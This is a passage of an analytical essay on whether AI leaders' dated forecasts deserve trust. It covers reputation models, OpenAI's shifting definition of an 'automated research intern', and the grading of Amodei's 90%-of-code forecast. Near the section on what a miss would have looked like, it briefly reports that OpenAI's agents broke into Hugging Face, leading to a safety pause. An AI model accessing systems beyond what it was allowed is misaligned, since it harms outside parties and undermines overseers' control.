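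Speakers who build up trust and then exploit it, as enemies do in Sobel's model, gain nothing in this model over those who keep their score at one well-chosen level. In simulations, they did gain when switching from honesty to lying carried a fixed cost, or when demand was seasonal. A company that raises money in occasional large rounds faces something like seasonal demand, because it benefits most from being believed during a round. That would give it a reason to be more honest between rounds than during them.

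Whether anyone detects a false claim can depend on what the claim led people to do. Ko's *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models listeners who suspect that a speaker's signals are worthless and check this against their own results. A buyer learns how good a product is, but someone talked out of buying it does not. If the action the speaker wants leaves listeners equally well off whatever the truth, they never lose trust in the signals that would persuade them best in a single meeting. A small laboratory that abandons a project because a larger one says it has nearly finished would be such a listener. It could not tell from its own results whether it had been misled, though it might still find out from the news.

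One can test for unrecorded misses by listing all of a leader's dated predictions that have come due, then counting how many of the successes and how many of the misses received a published verdict. If nearly all the successes did and most of the misses did not, the leader's public record overstates her accuracy. This would happen if companies announced the goals they reached and did not mention the others.

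### Detection and delay

Detection and delay can both enter the honesty inequality. Suppose the exaggerated prediction falls due in T years, and the audience recognises the miss with probability d. If it does, the leader loses b, the yearly value of being believed, in that year and every later year. Those losses are worth b/(1−δ) at the due date and δ^T·b/(1−δ) today, and she incurs them only with probability d. She therefore stays honest if

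g ≤ dδ^T·b/(1−δ).

With certain detection after one year, this is the original condition. With b = 1 and δ = 0.8, the largest gain she will pass up is:

| Detection probability | Due in 1 year | Due in 2 years | Due in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

*Limits are in years' worth of being believed; the values are illustrative.*

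Poor detection weakens the deterrent more than delay does over the periods that AI leaders usually name. Lowering the detection probability from 1 to 0.25 has the same effect as postponing the due date by about six years. Amodei's forecast about code had at most six months to run, and OpenAI's March 2028 goal had 29 months when Altman announced it in October 2025. If detection is certain, the limits for those two dates are about 4.5 and 2.9. The longer wait removes about a third of the deterrent, but a vague definition of an automated researcher could remove much more. Also, d probably falls as T rises, because reporters move to other subjects and audiences forget the wording.

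Delay does more harm when a leader makes new predictions before the old ones fall due. Suppose she exaggerates every year, each time about something five years away, and that people stop believing her after the first recognised miss. She then collects five years of extra gains before anyone can catch her. Even if every miss is recognised, she stays honest only if the yearly gain is at most δ^5·b/(1−δ^5), or about 0.49, compared with 1.6 for a single exaggeration. With dates one year away, the limit is 4 in both cases.

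Leaders who exploited the lack of punishment for missed predictions would replace each date with a later one before it fell due. They would also exaggerate their distant predictions more than their near ones. Larger errors on distant dates would be weak evidence of this, since distant events are harder to forecast. Stronger evidence would be a leader whose near predictions erred in both directions but whose distant predictions were nearly always too early.

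### Leaving before the date arrives

A speaker who knows she is making her last prediction to an audience has no reason to protect her credibility. In Morris's model, biased advisers always push their preferred answer in the final round. Good advisers also stop caring about reputation then, which makes them candid. If the audience knows both what the speaker wants and which round is the last, reputation can fail to restrain her in earlier rounds too. She will exaggerate in the last round whatever has happened before, so the audience will ignore her then. It therefore can't deter her from exaggerating in the round before by threatening to stop listening. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Cripps and colleagues recall that theorists explained how cooperation could survive in such finite games by assuming that the audience is unsure what kind of person it faces.

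A missed prediction goes unpunished if the speaker is no longer exposed to the audience's verdict when the date arrives. If s is the probability that she is still exposed then, the limit becomes sdδ^T·b/(1−δ). Suppose a prediction is due in two years (T = 2), the audience would recognise a miss half the time (d = 0.5), and she has an even chance of having sold her shares and left by then (s = 0.5). With b = 1 and δ = 0.8, the limit is 0.8, a fifth of the limit when detection is certain after one year and she has no chance of leaving.

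A share sale can end the relationship in this way. Investors who buy because of a prediction for 2028 can't recover their money from sellers who cashed out in 2026 merely by ceasing to believe them. Success can also end it, because a company that has raised enough to finish its project, or whose customers can judge its product for themselves, depends less on being believed than it did when it made the prediction. Research automation might even reduce the need for the recruits whom bold dates help to attract, so a laboratory that automated most of its research, but late, could have little further need of the people it had disappointed.

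However, founders usually keep much of their stock after a stock-market listing, and a listed company has to answer to investors every quarter and can be sued over what it told them. For a leader who intends to stay, a listing may therefore make reputation matter for longer and to more people. The last-period problem is more serious for early backers and for executives who are about to leave.

If this mechanism were at work, a leader would make bolder predictions as a sale approached, and the predicted dates would tend to fall after insiders were free to sell. Predictions made before a sale would also be less accurate than the ones the same person made afterwards. A single coincidence of timing can't establish that the mechanism is at work.

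### When looking well informed pays better than candour

In the cases so far, a stronger penalty would make speakers more honest. But *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) found that concern for reputation can itself stop people from telling the truth. The expert in their model has no stake in the listener's decision and wants only to seem well informed. She reports on a question after receiving private information about it. The audience later learns the answer, compares it with her report, and revises its opinion of her ability.

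In their simplest case there are two possible answers. Suppose the expert's information is right 70 percent of the time. She can be honest in equilibrium only if the audience, before hearing from her, gives each answer a probability between 30 and 70 percent. If the audience is 80 percent sure that research automation will come late and her information points to early, the two together give an early arrival only a 37 percent chance, so she is more likely to be proved right if she says "late". Before an audience that is 80 percent sure it will come early, she would say "early" even if her information pointed to late. Listeners who understand this learn nothing from her report, so they have no reason to think less of her if a prediction that matched their expectations turns out to be wrong.

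Ottaviani and Sørensen then let the expert's information vary continuously, as it would if it concerned a date. They found complete honesty impossible except in very special conditions, such as when the audience has no prior view. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what the audience expects, because an extreme prediction makes them look poorly informed. The audience allows for the shading, and in equilibrium experts can convey only coarse messages. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 1999), an earlier version of the theory, the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages. An expert could credibly convey that the date would be earlier than people think, but not how much earlier, and the audience would learn about her ability only slowly.

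Whether experts gain from cautious or bold forecasts depends largely on whether they know their own ability. Able experts have better information, so their honest forecasts tend to lie further from the consensus. If experts know their own ability and the audience takes each forecast as an honest belief, experts gain by exaggerating, because a bold forecast makes them look better informed. Heads of AI laboratories probably have a fair idea of how much they know that outsiders don't, so this model may fit them better than the cautious one.

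The theories disagree about which way reputation distorts predictions. Morris's good adviser avoids whatever a biased person would say, even if everybody expects it. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, replied that unbiased experts will sometimes deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputation. A laboratory head who worries about seeming to promote her company would therefore push her dates later, while one who wants to look like an insider would push them earlier. Her dates depend on what the audience suspects about her as well as on what it expects to happen.

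Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected them to be truthful. The experimenters also observed two kinds of behaviour that the standard theory doesn't predict.

To detect the distortion outside a laboratory, Ottaviani and Sørensen propose checking whether the expert's private information would have improved her published forecast. If so, she held something back. They concede that outsiders rarely see that information. For an AI company, leaked documents or evidence in a lawsuit could reveal it. Without such documents, the visible signs would be dates that cluster around what the audience already believes, or around a few stock phrases, and that move together when opinion moves. Ottaviani and Sørensen also point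 out that payments tied to the expert's report could restore honesty, at a cost.

The model assumes that the expert's report affects neither the outcome nor what the audience can observe about it. This is roughly true of Amodei's forecast about code, but not of a target such as OpenAI's research intern, where the speaker's own company does the work and measures the result. A leader who wanted to look competent would announce goals she was already confident of meeting and leave the exact test open until she knew the results.

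## OpenAI's target of an automated research intern by September 2026

OpenAI did not settle the test for its research intern until it published a written definition in the same post that announced success. It is hard to tell whether the company expected to succeed when it named the date, because its leaders expressed several levels of confidence within one hour.

### The October 2025 livestream

OpenAI (2025) broadcast the livestream on 28 October, the day it announced a new corporate structure, and Pachocki presented the research goals. The company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, which would use a large amount of computing power. It wanted a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously, and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", by March 2028. Pachocki warned that the dates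 could be quite wrong, but said OpenAI planned its work around them. Altman then called both goals plausible and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before."

Altman sounded more confident when he talked about money. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of data centres and equipment, and he said it would need much more if Pachocki's work succeeded, "which we think it will". Later a viewer asked how far the company's internal models were ahead of its released ones. Altman replied that OpenAI develops many pieces separately, can predict fairly well what they will do together, and already had a lot of them. He thought the September goal gave the company a realistic chance of a very important advance. So OpenAI seems to have had private grounds for the date. An investor who heard only the part about data centres would also have heard a firmer prediction than a viewer who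 heard only the warning.

Neither Pachocki nor Altman named a benchmark, a type of task or a judge that would determine whether OpenAI had built the intern. Pachocki's words implied that it would speed up OpenAI's own researchers. Altman added on X the next day, according to Kellogg's copy of the post, that it would run on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. Kellogg's thread also includes a post by a user called xjdr, who said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already ran most of xjdr's experiments. Under a loose enough definition of the intern, OpenAI therefore already had part of it when it set the goal.

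Pachocki measured models' abilities by how long people would need to do the same tasks. He put the models of October 2025 at about five hours because they matched the best contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. He didn't say how many hours an automated research intern would have to reach.

### How the intern got a definition

Outsiders described the target in more ambitious terms than OpenAI had. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described an intern that would speed up human scientific research, though Pachocki had spoken only of OpenAI's researchers. In February 2026, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, credited OpenAI with plans for hundreds of thousands of interns, though Altman's figure had been for chips. Someone who remembered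 either version could reasonably have called the result in September a miss.

OpenAI first gave a task length for the intern in March 2026, in Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review. He said OpenAI was looking for a system that people could give tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Heaven described the intern as able to take on a small number of specific research problems "by itself".

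At about the same time, a podcast host asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the milestone, and whether he looked at a particular workflow. He named none, according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He distinguished an intern from a fully automated researcher by how long the system could work autonomously and how specific its instructions had to be. An intern could take a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. He didn't expect any system that year to respond usefully to "Go solve alignment", that is, to work out by itself how to make AI reliably act as people intend. These criteria rank systems against each other, but he gave no threshold at which a system counts as an intern. He also said OpenAI was "on track", and his main evidence was that its staff now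 used Codex for most of their coding.

Measured by task length, OpenAI may have been further along than that. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reported that AI could now do in a weekend experiments that had taken Pachocki a week of coding, although he still wouldn't let it design a whole project. A week of coding is arguably a task of "a few days", so he could have declared the goal met in March. He didn't, which suggests that he had something harder in mind, perhaps greater reliability or a wider range of work.

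Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, used a different test in July when The Information asked him about progress towards the automated intern. He said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, which is close to what "intern-level" ordinarily means. An outsider could have tested this by giving the same assignments to interns and to the model, but Brown was only reporting his own preference.

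On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. It used "research intern" to mean a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

| When | Length of task | Human role | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, livestream and X post | None given | None given | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers; runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs |
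| March 2026, Heaven | A few days | People set the goals; the system solves specific problems "by itself" | None given |
| Spring 2026, podcast | None given | People supply specific ideas | None given |
| September 2026, OpenAI's post | Includes tasks of a few days | People direct the work | Tasks are well defined |

The task length stayed the same after March, so OpenAI did not invent that part of the definition to fit its results. The human role grew, however. In spring, Pachocki had distinguished an intern from a researcher by how long the system could work autonomously, but the September definition doesn't limit how often a person may step in. It also no longer includes a number of GPUs. These changes made the goal easier to meet, but that doesn't show OpenAI made them for that reason. Pachocki had told Heaven in March that people would stay in charge and set the goals, and "human direction"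 could be a loose summary of the same idea.

### What OpenAI measured

The post's most widely repeated figure is that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, whatever it achieves in that time, so a researcher who ran four agents side by side for a little over six hours would reach 3.1 even if each agent did only a short job. Heavy users probably account for much of the total, because researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the median researcher used just over $600. The figure therefore measures how much OpenAI's staff use agents and isn't evidence that any agent completed a task of several days.

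OpenAI measured success more directly with what it called an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorted researchers' sessions by outcome. It grouped tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the last six months, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents had, hypothetically, succeeded at 40 percent of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 20 percent without help.

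None of the figures in OpenAI's text covers tasks of "a few days". Three working days are 24 hours, which is three to six times as long as the longest tasks for which it gave a number. Success on shorter tasks is a poor guide to success on longer ones, because errors add up. If an agent had an even chance of getting through each day of a three-day task, and one bad day ruined the result, it would finish one task in eight. Human direction is partly meant to prevent this, so the true rate could be much better, but OpenAI did not publish it. This may be because OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and left out of its graph any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Long tasks are probably rarer and harder to judge than short ones.

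The figures for shorter tasks give some reason to doubt the claim. In October 2025 Pachocki estimated, based on competitions, that the models could handle tasks of about five hours. Eleven months later, researchers were still intervening in most successful tasks of about that length, and OpenAI added that agents needed more steering as tasks grew more complex. These results are consistent with the September definition, since a system can do some multi-day tasks with help without being able to do most of them. But that is a weaker claim than many readers would take from the word "intern", because employers expect an intern to finish most short assignments.

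OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research, using a classification from the research organisation Epoch AI. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they produced. The amount of text understates the role of planning, because a decision about what to study next can fit in a paragraph while the code to study it runs to thousands of lines. But OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

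OpenAI kept only one criterion from the livestream, that the intern should speed up its researchers, and the evidence for it is the least exact. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This is a good sign that agents remove some delays, though OpenAI presented it as anecdote. Because its figures were consistent with what many staff already felt, the company concluded that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research.

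### How outsiders read the claim

Some news reports repeated OpenAI's claim with little change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gave the company's figures and its definition. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern' to carry out*, put "menial tasks" in the headline, which understates OpenAI's claim. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result. It considered the numbers probably accurate and suggested watching whether OpenAI's models improved faster than before. Outsiders can observe this, but they would struggle to tell whether any speedup came from automated research or from buying more chips.

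OpenAI had answers to some of this criticism. It published an appendix on its methods, called its measurements preliminary, and warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as its usage figures might suggest. OpenAI itself published the figure on interventions, which critics found most useful and which a company interested only in promotion could have left out. It also asked for a rule requiring it and its rivals to disclose such progress publicly. If governments adopted one, OpenAI would lose some of its freedom to choose which numbers to show. For now it still has that freedom, and nobody outside the company can rerun the classifier on the sessions.

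The futurist Ramez Naam read the data as evidence that progress was modest. In September 2026, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued partly that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short chunks of research, and another writer, Theo Jaffee, made the related point that AI hadn't fully automated even the smaller tasks. Naam was disputing the idea of a runaway acceleration, and a laboratory could have a useful AI intern without one, so both he and OpenAI could be right.

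Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bears more closely on the intern's reliability. Writing in November, he found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time in real internal work had grown far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from benchmarks implied. He blamed benchmarks that favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, which are rare in real research. Pachocki's original yardstick, programming contests, has the same fault because contest problems have exact answers.

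Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR, which measures AI capabilities, studied the company's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for most, perhaps 80 percent, of a recent acceleration in its progress. Noahpinion pointed out that much of the data is private, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. Still, METR is an outside body that published its own judgment, and no outside body did the same for OpenAI's intern.

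In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a test that OpenAI did not control. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

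This supports OpenAI's claim about as much as it undermines it. The questions were open-ended, and OpenAI had claimed only that its intern would handle well-defined tasks, so agents that could handle the engineering over six days fit its definition quite well. They fall far short of the system OpenAI wants by 2028. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better, but the design shows that outsiders can grade research agents without inside access to a lab.

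### What a miss would have looked like

OpenAI declared success 24 days before the end of September 2026, so the case did not test whether a miss brings a penalty. It clearly met the first of the six conditions for a penalty, because the target had a definite deadline. It probably also met the fourth, because the press had followed the goal since the livestream and would have reported an admitted failure widely.

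The second and third conditions were weak. Only OpenAI could resolve the prediction, and it hadn't fixed the terms. If its agents had been worse, the company could have said nothing in September, and journalists would have had to prove that a system they couldn't see fell short. It could also have chosen an easier definition, since a system that handles well-defined one-day tasks would still have sounded like an intern to most readers. A public miss would therefore have required an admission by OpenAI or a leak, and a system that fell short of almost every meaning of "intern".

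OpenAI would also have had a respectable excuse for missing the target. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, fell sharply. People told in September that the intern was late could have blamed the safety pause, and some would have admired OpenAI for it. The excuse is a little weaker because researchers moved to other models when OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August. By OpenAI's figures, this made up for about 85 percent of the lost computing in the work it analysed.

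OpenAI could easily have stated its goal in a way that would make failure clear. Before the deadline, it could have given an outside examiner 40 research tasks of two to four days each, allowed one human intervention per day, and promised that its system would complete at least 20 to the satisfaction of the researchers who proposed them. Kirgis and colleagues used much the same kind of grader.

OpenAI probably reached its goal by the September definition, since completing some multi-day tasks under supervision is a low bar. The published data don't settle whether the system passes Brown's test of being better than a human intern at most tasks. Few people would call the result a clear miss. But this success is weak evidence that OpenAI's next date can be trusted, because a careless forecaster with the same freedom to define the goal would very likely have succeeded too.

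### The automated researcher of March 2028

OpenAI has said more about the second target than it had about the first at the same stage, but its descriptions have already changed. In October 2025 Pachocki described a fully automated researcher that could deliver larger projects autonomously. Heaven reported in March 2026 that the company planned a system of many agents for 2028 that could tackle problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki told him that at some point "you kind of have a whole research lab in a data center". By the distinction he drew on the podcast, a researcher would also need to work from much vaguer instructions than an intern. His other example of a request beyond the systems of 2026 was "Go improve model capability".

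In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was making strong progress towards its March 2028 date, and described its aim as an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". It had changed its description of the intern in the same way, from working by itself to working under direction. Supervision could mean that a person approves each project or corrects the system every few hours, and a laboratory could build a system that needs such frequent correction much sooner than one that needs only project approval.

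In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, Pachocki (2026) wrote that the core challenge of automating AI research was no longer "getting there" but doing so in a way that keeps people part of the process. He thought no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he wrote, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace". If the automated researcher is late, OpenAI can say that it chose to slow down. That may well be true, but outsiders would have trouble telling a deliberate slowdown from a technical failure unless the company announced each slowdown when it happened, as it did in the summer of 2026.

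The later internal figures that Naam used run to October 2026, and OpenAI has published more data since then. In November, according to thezvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #196*), the company showed how its models' perplexity during pretraining had improved over time and proposed this as an industry measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it can show how fast models are improving. It can't show whether people or machines did the research behind the improvement, so it can't settle whether an automated researcher exists.

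Outside forecasts differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data implies a much longer wait. OpenAI could make March 2028 a test of these two views by publishing, well before then, which projects the system must complete, how much supervision it may receive and who outside the company will judge the results. It has not yet done so.

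## Forecasts that AI would write most code

OpenAI could decide for itself what counted as an automated research intern. Dario Amodei had less freedom to interpret his forecast about programming, because it gave a percentage and a number of months. When that period ended, outsiders mostly judged the forecast wrong, but Amodei said it had come true.

### What Amodei said in March 2025

Amodei made the forecast while answering a question about jobs. The moderator had asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa living on a state income. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei replied that "we are not far from the world" in which AI wrote 90 percent of the code. He said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code".

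The first statement is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025. The second is only a claim that something might happen by 10 March 2026. Someone who gave it a 30 percent chance could have used the same words, so hardly any outcome could prove the second statement wrong.

He also said programmers would still have to decide what to build, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive for as long as they did those tasks. He expected AI to take over the tasks eventually, but gave no date. He didn't forecast that programmers would lose their jobs in 2025, though some of his critics later judged him as if he had.

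### Whose code, and which code

Amodei never said whose code he meant. "What we are finding" suggests Anthropic's own experience, but he was talking about whole industries, and most listeners would have taken him to mean code by programmers everywhere. Fore reported it at the time as 90 percent of "all the code produced". Amodei later defended the forecast only for Anthropic and some companies it worked with.

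He also didn't say which code counted. Programmers usually count merged code, which a team has accepted into the shared codebase. AI tools also produce many short scripts that people run once and throw away. Suppose that in one week a team merges 1,000 lines written by its engineers and 1,000 written by AI, and AI also writes 8,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has written 50 percent of the merged code and 90 percent of all the code.

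AI can also write a high share of the code without replacing any human work. If the engineers keep writing 1,000 lines a week and AI adds 9,000 lines of tests that nobody would have written before, AI's share is again 90 percent. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* described the forecast as covering code "previously churned out by software developers". On that reading, this team would not have automated any of that code.

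### The verdicts

In the first week of September 2025, a few days before the six months were up, The Information assessed the forecast by asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whose answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI wrote about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production. These estimates are weak evidence because they rest on a chatbot's reading of surveys. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a startup that is building an AI data scientist, judged the forecast less harshly. He wouldn't have been surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, but he thought its share of the code behind the scenes was significantly lower.

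ITPro also called the forecast a miss, and compared it with figures for AI-written code from Google (over 25 percent) and Microsoft (about 30 percent). Google's figure dated from late 2024 and Microsoft's from April 2025, so they show how far the industry had to go when Amodei made the forecast, not where it stood in September.

Amodei disagreed. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought his forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered, "On many teams, not uniformly."

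Both remarks appear in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the most careful of the gradings, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe. The post gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by looking only at Anthropic, and estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about 50 percent of the company's merged code. On a minority of teams, AI wrote around 90 percent. If one counted all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50. The post concluded that the forecast, in the ordinary meaning of its words, had not come true.

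The author drew these estimates from public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. Some readers thought they were too high. In the comments on the forum copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a developer with more than 20 years' experience wrote that even 50 percent seemed far too high. Another commenter replied that AI's share of his own code had probably reached that level a few months earlier.

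In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. In *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, Nolan (2026) reported both his claim and a company spokesperson's figure of 70 to 90 percent.

Two months later, the technology blog Daring Fireball returned to the forecast in *Claim Chowder* (2026). The blog's author had marked the anniversary in his calendar, expecting to laugh at Amodei, but he decided that Amodei had been wrong only in being "too facile". He suspected, without giving data, that AI now generated 90 percent or more of all new lines of code. In his view, Amodei had missed that much of this code was for apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written.

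### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Citing the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its stock-market listing, Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the codebase in September.

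| Date of the claim | Source | Claude's or AI's share | Code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90%, "absolutely true", then "on many teams" | Code at Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | 70–90% | Code across the company |
| June 2026 | Company post | Over 80% in May | Merged code |
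| October 2026 | Prospectus | Over 90% in September | "Contributions" to the codebase |

The claim that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code in January is hard to reconcile with the company's figure of only "over 80 percent" for May. Cherny may have been counting throwaway code, or judging the company by the people around him, since he said he hadn't edited a line by hand for two months. Amodei's "absolutely true" is equally hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's range three months later, which started at 70 percent.

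Where the statements conflict, executives gave higher numbers when speaking informally than the company gave in its prepared statements. This fits Redwood's advice not to trust Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks much, even about questions this simple.

A company can be sued over its prospectus, which gives it reason to be careful, but Anthropic left the main term in its own vague. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) noted that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, a change or a set of changes, and doesn't give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without human edits. Anthropic also stated that no outside party had verified several of its operating metrics. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, the 90% figure also advertises its product.

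### What the share leaves out

AI's share of a company's code can be high even if its engineers write as much by hand as before. Anthropic wrote in June that its engineers were shipping 8 times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. If each engineer still wrote as much by hand, one-eighth of the code would be human-written and AI's share would be 87.5 percent, which is consistent with "over 80 percent". The prospectus put the daily volume of code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. By the same arithmetic, AI's share would be about 98 percent.

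Anthropic says that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing line by line, so they probably write less code by hand than before. But AI's share of the code isn't enough to establish this. As one reader of Redwood's post noted, "The denominator isn't fixed," so the share can rise because total code grows, even if engineers write as much as before.

Lines of code also differ in difficulty. Another reader recalled an Anthropic employee saying something like "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%". Redwood's author guessed that AI writing 90 percent of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce. A commenter on the post would be surprised if they were less than four times as productive. The gain in speed matters more for research automation than the share of lines does, but neither Amodei's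 forecast nor any of the gradings measured it.

### How much one miss should cost a forecaster

Redwood also estimated the size of Amodei's error as "a little over 1 bit". The unit comes from the logarithmic score, which rates forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability that another did scores one bit higher.

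Amodei named a range of three to six months, so Redwood's author took his middle guess to be 4.5 months. On that basis the author credited him with a 65 percent chance of being right within six months, which leaves 35 percent for a miss. Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of a miss at 80 percent. The sceptic's lead is then

log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits.

A listener who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by about 2.3 to 1, or 70 percent to 30. A miss moved the audience about as much in the earlier example of candid and promotional speakers.

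The loss depends on how confident Amodei was, and he gave no probability for the code forecast. If he was 90 percent sure, the sceptic's lead would be log₂(0.80/0.10), or 3 bits, and the listener should favour the sceptic by 8 to 1. If he thought the chances were even, the lead would be only 0.7 bits. When a leader gives no probability, people have to guess the penalty, and his admirers and critics will guess differently.

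A yes-or-no score also ignores how late the event is. Redwood's author had in mind comparing forecasts spread over many possible dates, which accounts for the delay. Suppose Amodei split his remaining 35 percent into 20 percent for the second six months and 15 percent for any later time, while the sceptic gave 55 percent to "later than a year". If the event took more than a year, the sceptic's lead would grow to log₂(0.55/0.15), or 1.9 bits. These figures are for Anthropic alone, and the author thought the forecast looked substantially worse as a claim about all professional software engineering.

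### The complaint that Amodei did not admit the miss

Redwood's author was more concerned about what Amodei said afterwards than about the missed date. When Amodei said "absolutely true", he was describing his own company at the time, and he could have asked a colleague for the number. By Sobel's reasoning, that statement therefore counts more against his honesty than the missed date does.

The author did not go so far as to call it a lie, and thought Amodei's looser September figure of "70, 80, 90%" came from a vague sense of the share, which he had expressed somewhat misleadingly. In October Amodei qualified "absolutely true" as soon as Benioff questioned it, so anyone who listened to the whole exchange could have understood the situation almost correctly. But he never clearly withdrew the first version, and reporters repeated it. The author blamed Amodei for this rather than the reporters,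 and pointed out that he had reason to leave the mistake uncorrected, because it made his forecast look right and made AI seem to be advancing faster.

The author thought this mattered more for Anthropic than for most companies, because part of its plan for preventing catastrophes relies on governments and the public believing what it tells them about how capable and dangerous its models are. If people learn to discount its statements about code, they may also discount its warnings. The author proposed that Anthropic publish the share of code written by AI in an official document, such as the system card it releases with a new model, and explain how it measured it. The author said that specific claims in system cards were still believable, because they go through more safeguards against error before publication.

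The post's author also feared that criticism like this would encourage company leaders to stop making specific predictions, and promised to make a point of praising any chief executive who made useful short-term ones. Examples include which software tasks AI will be able to do unaided within the next 3 to 12 months, or how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers. Morris's model of cautious advisers gives reason for the same worry. The criticism was too mild to silence anyone, and three months later Amodei made another dated prediction about software.

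### How late the forecast was

The case for Amodei is that he was right about the direction and, at Anthropic, not far off on timing. AI wrote almost none of the company's merged code in early 2025, about half by October on Redwood's estimate, and over 80 percent in May 2026. If the prospectus measures roughly the same thing, the share passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, which is 14 to 18 months after he spoke and 8 to 12 months after his latest date. Redwood's author, with the benefit of hindsight, expected it to take 9 to 15 months in all, and that may also have been slightly too short.

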